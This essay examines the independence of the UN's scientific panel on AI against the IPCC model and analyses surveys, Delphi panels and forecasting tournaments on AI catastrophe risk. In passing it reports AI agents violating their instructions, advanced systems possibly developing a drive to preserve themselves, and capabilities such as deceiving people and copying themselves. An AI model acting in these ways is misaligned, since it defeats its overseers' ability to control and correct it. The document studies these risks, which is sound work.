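The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, ties governments much more closely to its conclusions than the AI report does. Scientists write its long reports, but governments approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, as Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. A government that has approved a sentence cannot easily claim later that it never accepted the science. A new government can reject the sentence, but it must publicly reverse its country's position, whereas the United States could withdraw from the AI report without breaking a promise.

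The main argument for giving governments a role in the text is that officials take a report seriously because they have had to fight over it. *The science of AI is too important to be left to the scientists*, an article that compares AI with the IPCC, argues that "scientific independence is often a recipe for political irrelevance".

But the fight can also change what the report says. For example, scientists might draft the sentence "No known method can reliably keep a highly autonomous AI system under human control." A government with a large AI industry might reject it but accept "Methods of controlling highly autonomous AI systems have limitations." Every delegation could approve the second version, but readers would learn much less from it. For this reason, Tucker and colleagues regard government approval as the IPCC's most serious independence problem.

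A government that expects its country to suffer from a technology it does not control might refuse a sentence that plays down the danger. Officials can also improve a summary by asking scientists to explain a vague claim, and the full chapters remain available to anyone who wants more detail. Even so, a sentence that every government must accept is likely to be cautious, and the best-prepared objections will probably be to warnings that threaten a powerful industry.

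Government approval also takes time. An IPCC assessment takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. On that schedule, an AI assessment begun after the Bletchley Park summit would arrive around 2030. Approval only partly explains the delay, since the drafts also go through extensive review, and the equivalent body for biodiversity takes about three years. Even three years is long in a field where Bengio's team needed two extra updates between annual editions.

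The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested a compromise in *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), while diplomats were still negotiating the design of the UN's panel. To balance scientific independence with political legitimacy, experts would write an annual report and a separate advisory council could review it. The council could record objections without every sentence needing unanimous approval.

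### How the UN chose its panel

The General Assembly resolution that established the Global Dialogue also created the UN Scientific Panel. Negotiators disagreed about how much influence governments should have on the panel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted governments to give it some administrative guidance and play a larger part in nominating experts. Wealthier countries opposed any channel for government influence.

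The Secretary-General drew up a shortlist and member states appointed the panel. The members say they had full discretion over the contents of their first report. Governments therefore had more say in choosing its writers than they have for the *International AI Safety Report*, but they did not gain the power over the text that they have at the IPCC.

| Report | What governments do | Who decides the final wording | Time between main reports |
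|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | Nominate advisers | The chair and writers | About 1 year |
| UN Scientific Panel report | Appoint the members | The members | 1 year |
| IPCC Summary for Policymakers | Approve each line | Governments, with the scientists | 6–7 years |

The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Russia and Iran have one member each, though neither has a nominee on the advisory panel for the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. All 40 serve in a personal capacity, so the two Americans do not represent the US government, and their agreement cannot replace the support it withheld in February.

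### What the UN panel found

The panel published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July 2026, five days before the Global Dialogue opened. Its members concluded that AI is advancing faster than people can measure or govern it. They wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that evidence of AI agents violating their instructions is growing.

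They also cited a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. That length would grow eightfold in a year at the fastest rate in this range, but only a little over threefold at the slowest.

The panel covered several harms that Bengio's team had left out or treated more briefly. It reported that AI-generated child sexual abuse material is circulating more often, and it linked chatbots that reinforce users' false beliefs to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. It also estimated that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Most countries, including many wealthy ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

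The panel's strongest warning is that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The executive summary does not give a probability for this. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, told UN News that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable. A government could accept that statement and still think such harm extremely unlikely. Like the *International AI Safety Report*, the panel's summary gives governments material for level 2 but leaves them to make their own estimates at level 3.

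Neither group recommends policies. The UN panel's co-chairs argued that recommendations would politicise its role as a source of evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Mila reports that the co-chairs instead described the report as a common baseline. Leaving out recommendations should make it easier for governments that want different policies to use the same evidence.

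Some campaigners think the panel was too timid. The Manushya Foundation accused it of describing harms in detail while refusing to name who profits from them, and argued that "the problem was never a lack of evidence, but a lack of political will". That is a fair objection to anyone who expects evidence alone to produce regulation. But if the panel had called for bans on particular products, governments that sell or depend on those products would have had a reason to reject its findings too.

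The panel did not completely separate evidence from advice. For instance, its members wrote that AI could widen inequality without investment in skills and labour-market institutions, which a finance minister could reasonably read as a recommendation. The other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, was more direct in her interview with UN News, saying that "the cost of waiting is rising" and asking whether the UN's member states would act.

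### How independent is the UN panel?

UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the panel "fully independent" when he introduced the report, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). A week later, Tucker and colleagues, who study AI policy at Umeå University in Sweden, argued that the panel had not shown it was fully independent. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating a scientific panel, so the criticism did not come from opponents of the idea.

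Tucker and colleagues' best-supported complaint is about money and personal interests. The panel named its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose wealth comes from the technology sector. It did not publish the amounts or conditions of the donations, or declarations of interest from individual members. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of improper influence, but other scientific bodies do more to guard against it. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and an IPCC committee reviews report authors' declarations in confidence.

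They also object to how the panel handled disagreement. Its mandate is to document consensus and disagreement among scientists, but the members offered a "broad consensus" and noted only that nobody had to endorse every point. The panel's treatment of catastrophic risk supports this criticism. Bengio's other team told readers that some experts find catastrophic loss of control implausible and explained why. In its executive summary, the UN panel warns of catastrophic outcomes without mentioning those experts. A government that later discovers the dispute may trust the rest of the report less.

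The panel's sources are a harder problem. Tucker and colleagues note that the panel warned against relying on developers' assessments of their own systems, then relied heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. The panel could have explained how it accounted for this, but some reliance was unavoidable because developers often control access to the models and to information about how they work.

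Tucker and colleagues are less convincing when they say that the panel favoured frontier AI and catastrophic risk over the harms of existing systems. The executive summary gives at least as much space to existing harms, including sexual deepfakes, cyberattacks and damage to mental health. They are right, though, that the panel did not explain how it chose its priorities, so readers cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or the interests of prominent members.

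The question is more pressing because the two groups of scientists overlap. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel. Two more UN panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the report's 2026 edition, and a fourth, Balaraman Ravindran, was India's nominee for the 2025 edition. Shared members can help the groups divide the work. Bengio's team narrowed the 2026 edition partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel.

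But the overlap also makes agreement between the reports less informative. Tanner and colleagues write that participants at a July 2026 meeting of AI policy specialists thought views of AI risk were converging across international forums, partly because the two reports covered many of the same issues. The reports share a chair, several contributors and much of the underlying research, so they were likely to reach similar conclusions. Their agreement is still stronger evidence than one report alone, since most of the UN panel's 40 members had no listed role in the 2026 edition, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent reports.

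Tucker and colleagues propose that the panel publish its methods and records of its discussions, present competing views where members disagree, and state how confident it is in each finding. They also want a committee to manage conflicts of interest, and pooled funding so that no donor can be linked to a particular report. The panel could adopt many of these measures without new authority from governments. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

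## What do surveys of AI researchers find about the risk?

The two scientific reports describe catastrophic risks from AI without saying how likely they are. Surveys of AI researchers collect estimates of that likelihood. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run four such surveys since 2016. In the latest, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean answer was 18.3%. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

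Individual answers varied widely. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. About a quarter put it at 1% or less, according to the percentiles in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* The researchers are far from agreement at level 3, on how likely the risk is. But 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety, so Hanania goes too far when he concludes that "the field can't agree on anything".

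### How the survey works

For the latest round of its survey, AI Impacts emailed researchers at 19,874 addresses who had published in 2023 at any of six leading conferences and journals, including the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. About 10% replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts analysed the answers of 1,580.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains the method, using the very similar 2023 survey as an example. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Respondents received about $50 for about 15 minutes of work. Each person saw a random selection of the questions, so the survey could cover more subjects without taking longer. Respondents answered alone, unlike members of a Delphi panel.

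Inviting everyone who has published at certain venues prevents the organisers from choosing people whose views they like. However, publishing in AI research doesn't show that someone knows much about its dangers. This method also misses some of the people closest to frontier AI. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less at these venues.

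### The median and the mean

Suppose ten researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 80%. The median, or midpoint of the ranked answers, is 5%, and the mean, or average, is 17.4%. Four of the ten answered 10% or more. Newspapers could accurately report that the typical researcher sees a 5% risk, that researchers put the risk at 17% on average, or that 40% of researchers see at least a 1-in-10 chance of catastrophe.

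The mean is so much higher because the two most worried people contribute 130 of the 174 points. If they had answered 11% and 12%, the median would still be 5%. The median therefore better describes a typical researcher. An official who wanted to combine the ten forecasts into one with equal weight for each would use the mean, but two people would largely determine the result.

In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers, of whom 1,321 answered its general question about extinction or disempowerment. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that the answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

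The median answer to this question doubled between 2023 and the latest round, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few people change their answers. If the two people in the example who answered 5% had answered 10% instead, the median would have doubled while the mean rose by one percentage point, to 18.4%. The two rounds also had different respondents and response rates, so the change may partly reflect who replied.

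### The effect of the wording

In 2023 AI Impacts asked four questions about this kind of catastrophe. Each respondent received the first question in the table and one of the other three, chosen at random.

| What the question asked about | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcomes, with human extinction as an example | 5% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
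| Human inability to control AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |

The third result is odd because the third question should have produced a probability no higher than the second. Inability to control AI is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe. A plausible explanation is that naming a cause made the catastrophe easier to imagine. The 100-year limit did not change the median, even though some respondents might have expected the danger to come after that.

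The choice of question also changes how many researchers appear seriously worried. In the peer-reviewed paper on the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. Because not every wording produced a majority, campaigners and sceptics could each cite the result that suits them.

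AI Impacts concludes more cautiously that the median was at least 5% whichever way it asked. This is true of the four wordings it tried, but all of them asked for a percentage. The *FAQ* discusses a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues that gave some respondents examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance that lightning will kill a person, and asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X" instead of a percentage. These estimates were almost a million times lower than the usual ones.

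AI Impacts replies that, to its knowledge, the effect has appeared only once. It also argues that someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. This is a good defence of the median but a weaker one of the lowest answers, and AI Impacts accepts that many people who enter 0% or 1% may mean something much smaller. It could settle the question by randomly giving half of its next respondents the "1 in X" format.

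Researchers answer other questions about the future inconsistently too. In the latest round, they gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2098. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts is unsure of the reason. The gap is a good reason not to treat 10% as a measurement, though it does not show that the risk estimates are too high or too low.

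### What the number refers to

The survey question covers both extinction and "disempowerment", which AI Impacts added to include outcomes in which some people survive but humanity has permanently lost control of its future. As a result, nobody knows how much of the 10% refers to extinction. Two researchers could both answer 10% even if one meant a 9% chance of disempowerment and a 1% chance of extinction, while the other meant extinction alone. AI Impacts lists this ambiguity among the survey's main weaknesses and thinks the share for literal extinction may be low, partly because some respondents mentioned other dangers in their written comments.

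The general question also has no time frame. A government would respond differently to a 10% risk over the next decade than to the same risk over the next thousand years.

The question also doesn't specify what governments will do in the meantime. As one reader of Hanania's article pointed out, some optimistic forecasts probably assume that governments will ban or restrict the technology. A researcher might put the risk at 2% because she expects strict regulation. If ministers took her answer as reassurance and dropped their plans to regulate, they would remove the reason her estimate was low.

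Other critics object to the survey's emphasis on catastrophe. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined an invitation to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts points out that half of the respondents rated everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. That makes it less likely that frightening questions raised everyone's risk estimates. But if many people with Dietterich's doubts also declined, their opinions are missing from the results.

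### The researchers who did not reply

Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), by Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk might not have opened the survey. About nine in ten of the people invited to the latest round did not reply, so their views could matter a great deal. AI Impacts reported that 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If only a quarter of those who did not reply would have done the same, the share among everyone invited would be about 28%.

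AI Impacts' checks on the 2023 survey make some kinds of bias unlikely, including bias from sceptics giving up halfway. About 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the end. Even if everyone who left early or skipped the extinction question had been among the least worried, the median answer to that question would still have been 5%.

Committed campaigners probably did not produce this result. The most persuasive evidence comes from a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about it little or very little gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else, and they are unlikely to have filled in the survey to spread alarm. Only about 10% of respondents called the subject a particular interest.

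Some researchers might still have recognised the organisers and guessed what the survey was about. In 2022, Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI. Response rates were similar across the versions. She calls this an informal test rather than a careful experiment.

None of these checks shows what non-respondents think. A researcher who deletes the email because she finds such predictions pointless may hold different views from one who has thought just as little about the subject but answers anyway. AI Impacts asked people who declined the latest survey for their reasons, but only 12 replied. Two said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as campaigns to slow AI down.

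AI Impacts also argues that its 15% response rate in 2023 was normal for a survey sent to so many people. But a normal response rate can still produce a biased result, and the rate has since fallen to 10%. The newest median is especially sensitive to this bias. Only a bare majority of the pooled answers were 10% or higher, so even a small excess of worried respondents could have raised the median from a lower figure. AI Impacts suggests a better test: offer some researchers much more than $50 and see whether the extra people who reply give different answers.

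### What researchers worry about most

A survey by University College London seems at first to contradict AI Impacts. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, in what they believe is the largest survey of its kind. They collected the answers in summer 2024, according to their first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025). Asked an open-ended question about their concerns, only 3% of respondents named existential risk as the main one, Portfolio reports. Karanam, a member of the team, wrote an article titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answered that the survey "suggests not".

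The two results are compatible. A researcher may think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe in the long run but name deepfakes as her main worry because they are already doing harm. AI Impacts' respondents also worried more about familiar problems. In the latest round, 83% said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% said it of a powerful AI system with badly set goals.

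That is still far more than 3%. An open question shows what comes to mind first, while a list shows how people react to a danger once someone has mentioned it. Both are useful, and a government could accurately cite the London survey to support a summit on existing harms or the AI Impacts survey to support one on severe risks.

The London survey's size does not make it more reliable, because thousands of extra answers would not correct for any bias in who responded. According to AI Impacts, the survey had a 4% response rate, and its researchers do not appear to report any attempt to measure non-response bias and excluded about a fifth of the completed surveys. AI Impacts has an interest in defending its method, but the low response rate is a serious weakness.

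Researchers who worry about AI also disagree on what to do. In AI Impacts' latest survey round, 34% of respondents said a faster pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a slower pace and 29% chose the current one. Support for a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9%.

The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October 2026 and found somewhat more support for slowing down, at least for the most advanced systems. Almost four in ten wanted to slow the development of those systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% found it very plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points,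 so the poll is too small to show whether opinion has moved since 2024. "Somewhat plausible" is also hard to compare with a percentage, since one person may use it for a 5% chance and another for 40%.

### Why researchers disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and received 111 responses (about 10%). He gives both 77% and 78% as the share of respondents who agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

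This is one of the highest levels of agreement in any of the surveys, but the statement is easy to accept. In the same survey, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The two percentages add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. They may think researchers should take a risk seriously even though activists exaggerate it.

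Field found that the other beliefs formed two clusters. People in the first see AI as a tool that humans can control. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the second see advanced AI as an agent that humans may be unable to control, and they expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself. A new study of a chatbot's errors is unlikely to settle this disagreement, because the two groups have different systems in mind.

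Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. One concept in that research is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different aims would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew less about it were more likely to think that people overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, since someone who finds the danger far-fetched has little reason to learn the vocabulary.

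His figures on familiarity also seem inconsistent. The abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. But in the detailed results, 37% said they knew at least a little about it, and the other 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The 21% matches the share who said they knew it well or knew a fair amount, so the abstract probably mislabels that group as everyone who had heard of it.

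Safety researchers disagreed strongly that the risks are overstated, while academics and people in industry leaned slightly towards agreeing. This comparison between professions is even weaker, because safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported Field's own work. The averages he reports for them are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven people answered these questions.

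### The effect of who is asked

Other groups can give much higher estimates than AI researchers. In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event. Before the talk, the 89 people who completed both surveys put the risk at 50.5% on average, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. Afterwards they put it at 56.9%.

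Only eight of the 89 attendees surveyed were faculty members or academic researchers, so this was not a survey of experts. Most had chosen to attend an evening talk about AI killing everyone. Before the talk, those who had read little about the subject were about as worried as those who had read a great deal, which suggests that their worry had more to do with choosing to attend than with knowledge.

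Kestin and Soares also asked the question differently. They told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which rules out the possibility that regulation prevents the catastrophe. They also offered seven ranges instead of a blank box, and four of the seven began at 40% or higher. Both changes may have raised the estimates, so the gap between the audience and the researchers may not come entirely from differences between the two groups.

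People inside the leading AI companies are harder to survey. The nonprofit Palisade Research has published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as SMARTmania reports in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that people from safety teams were overrepresented, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how many insiders are this worried.

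For international agreement, the most important gap in these surveys is the views of researchers in China. The AI Impacts data give only a rough indication of them. In 2023, people who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and their median estimate of the risk was higher. If more of them had taken part, the overall figures might have been higher too. But this group combines China with India, Japan and the rest of the continent, and a researcher who studied in Beijing may now work in California. The London survey drew respondents from more than 90 countries, according to Karanam, but it may not have had enough from any one country for a reliable comparison. Officials in Beijing have little reason to treat these numbers as the views of their own scientists until a survey asks the same questions of large samples of researchers working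 in China and the United States.

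## Do experts move closer together when they see each other's reasons?

In the most direct test so far, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks considering each other's arguments, and at the end the two groups' typical estimates still differed by a factor of more than 100. The researchers who answered the AI Impacts surveys worked alone, so some of the spread in their estimates could come from people who read a question differently or had never heard a good argument for the other side. Reading each other's reasons should reduce that kind of disagreement.

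### How a Delphi study works

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times and see the group's answers in between. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran one with 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025:

1. In September, the experts gave their ratings and could add written reasons.
2. In October, they saw how the whole panel's answers were distributed and read other members' reasons without names attached. They could then change their own answers.
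3. In November, they did the same with the October results.

Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a famous professor without knowing it, and lets the professor change her mind without embarrassment. The written reasons can also clear up misunderstandings. If two experts disagree about the risk from AI weapons because only one is counting cyberattacks, they can discover this and revise their answers. Ideally, any disagreement left after the last round doesn't come from misunderstandings.

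However, experts may also move towards the middle of the panel just because it is the middle, and the narrower spread would look the same as if they had learned something. To save the experts time, Saeri and colleagues filled in each person's earlier answers in the later rounds. This worked against convergence, because the easiest thing to do was to leave the answers unchanged.

The written comments show that panel members read one another's responses. One was surprised that more colleagues did not see arts and recreation as highly exposed to toxic content, and linked to a news investigation of Meta's chatbots. Another quoted two colleagues and asked whether "harm" meant all the harm AI does or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. A third dismissed other members' view of where bias comes from as "a mere hand-waving argument". The panel also saw AI-generated summaries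 of the comments, with the originals underneath, so members in a hurry may have read only the summaries.

### Who was on the panel

To qualify, experts needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Saeri and colleagues found them through a database they had compiled, nominations by other participants, a public self-nomination form, and professional networks. They could track responses only for the first two routes, where 163 of the 826 people invited (about 20%) took part. The other 109 or so participants presumably came through the form and the networks, and nobody knows how many people saw those invitations and ignored them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

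The panel included staff from the British and South Korean AI safety institutes and risk managers from banks, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Its members came from 37 countries, but 79% of those whose region is known were in North America or Europe. Only 17 were in Asia and two in Africa. Twelve worked for governments and nine for frontier AI companies. Many panel members are also among the paper's 188 authors, so the long author list is not independent support for the findings.

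Each of the 272 experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so no single estimate reflects the views of the whole group. The number who claimed expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for the difficulty of understanding how AI systems reach decisions. This rule kept people from guessing about unfamiliar subjects. But someone who has spent years studying AI and biological weapons probably chose the subject because it seemed dangerous, so the rule may also have raised the estimates.

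### What the panel estimated

The 24 risks included discrimination, loss of privacy, weapons, concentration of power and AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur by late 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Putting 20 points on "catastrophic" meant giving it a 20% chance.

They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they already do but add no new measures against AI risk. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce it. The table gives the panel's average probability of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

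| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems whose abilities, such as deceiving people, designing weapons or copying themselves, could cause mass harm through misuse, an accident or the systems' own behaviour. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

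Under business as usual, the panel put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The other 19 were still at 5% or more.

The 95% interval, 16.9–26.4%, describes how precisely the study measured the panel's average. Saeri and colleagues calculated it by repeatedly redrawing the panel at random from its own members and averaging the answers in each draw. The interval means that a similar group of experts would probably have given a similar average. Individual answers varied far more widely, and the true chance of catastrophe could lie well outside the interval.

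The mitigation figures do not measure the effect of any particular policy either. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the scenario description short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. One might have pictured voluntary testing and another a licensing law.

It would also be a mistake to add up the risks. The experts did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, which would be about 85% if there were 18 independent catastrophes, each with a 10% chance. The risks are not independent, since a terrorist attack with a biological weapon that AI helped to design could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

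The experts also disagreed about which risks were most concerning. Each of the 272 chose up to three, and the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was on only 26.8% of the lists. They agreed more about who should address the risks. For nearly every risk, the median expert considered developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, highly or primarily responsible.

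### What the panel meant by catastrophe

A harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage that is hard to price, such as the collapse of democracy around the world. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities combines these very different events without separating out deaths.

An expert could rate a risk at the top level for financial losses alone. One panel member wrote that losses from biased AI would be "extremely difficult to keep under $20b annually", and $20 billion a year adds up to $100 billion over five years. Saeri and colleagues had originally set the threshold for that level at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial with six experts because some risks, such as cybercrime, may already do more damage than that every year. The change left a gap in the scale. "Severe" still stopped at $10 billion, so a loss of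 $50 billion had no level.

The panel's estimates are therefore hard to compare with others. AI Impacts asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment, which is much worse than a $100 billion loss. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe as about 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030. An expert could give 20% on the Delphi panel's definition and 0.1% on the tournaments' definition without contradicting themselves.

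Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and nobody has tested whether these experts are. But Saeri and colleagues also move from level 3, how likely and severe a risk is, to level 4, what is intolerable, when they argue that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The frameworks they cite include American guidelines on dam safety. Engineers can draw on a long record of which dams failed and which held, while the AI panel had no such record for many of its risks.

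The argument still has some force. If the panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities were ten times too high, the chance would still be about 2% in five years. Few governments would accept a 2% chance of a million deaths, though some might accept a 2% chance of losing $100 billion. To set a threshold using the study, governments would need separate estimates for deaths and financial losses.

### How far did the panel converge?

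Comparing the experts' answers across the three rounds should show how much they changed their minds after reading each other's reasons. Saeri and colleagues focus on the panel's final answers, and the text of their paper gives no figures for how far the answers moved between rounds. They have published their data, so other researchers could calculate this.

Most experts expected harm that averaged out at around "substantial", but they still differed sharply on how likely a catastrophe was. They disagreed most about risks with no historical record, such as AI systems that pursue their own goals. Saeri and colleagues conclude that the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements.

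Any measure of convergence has to account for the experts who dropped out. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds, and the paper's text does not report whether the other 58 were more or less worried than those who stayed. Suppose five experts put a risk at 1, 5, 10, 15 and 60%, for an average of 18.2%. If the most worried one leaves, the average falls to 7.8% and the spread narrows sharply, although nobody has changed their mind. The fairest test would compare the September and November answers of the 214 who completed every round.

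### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried a more competitive approach. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. It brought together superforecasters, who have a measured record of accurate forecasts but are not necessarily experts in the field, and experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

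The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did not converge, despite four stages of discussion. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers wanted to reward people both for accurate forecasts and for giving reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants who knew something useful had a motive to share it and explain it well. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* described the hope that the experts' knowledge, the superforecasters' skill and cash prizes would lead the two groups to converge on good predictions.

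Prizes may have helped less on the most important questions. Organisers can check a forecast about an AI benchmark within a few years, but not one about human extinction by 2100. Participants therefore had little to lose by keeping their original opinions on such long-range questions.

### Eleven worried experts and eleven sceptics

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project in April and May 2023 to find out why the groups disagreed about AI. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the project. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out what divides them. The Institute chose 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. All of the concerned group were experts in relevant fields, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

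Over eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The table shows each group's median answer. "Existential catastrophe" here means human extinction or a similarly drastic collapse.

| | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, after | 20% | 0.12% |
| Hours spent on the project | 31 | 80 |
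| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Chance of very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The gap narrowed by five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. The arguments may explain only part of that change, since many participants said something else had changed their minds. In a group of 11, the median is also the sixth-highest answer, so one or two people changing their minds can move it.

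The Forecasting Research Institute considered several explanations. It found moderate evidence against the idea that people had not tried hard enough or had misunderstood each other, because they put in many hours and could summarise the other side's arguments well. However, one reader of the results noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out the claim that opened the group's own summary, which was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely.

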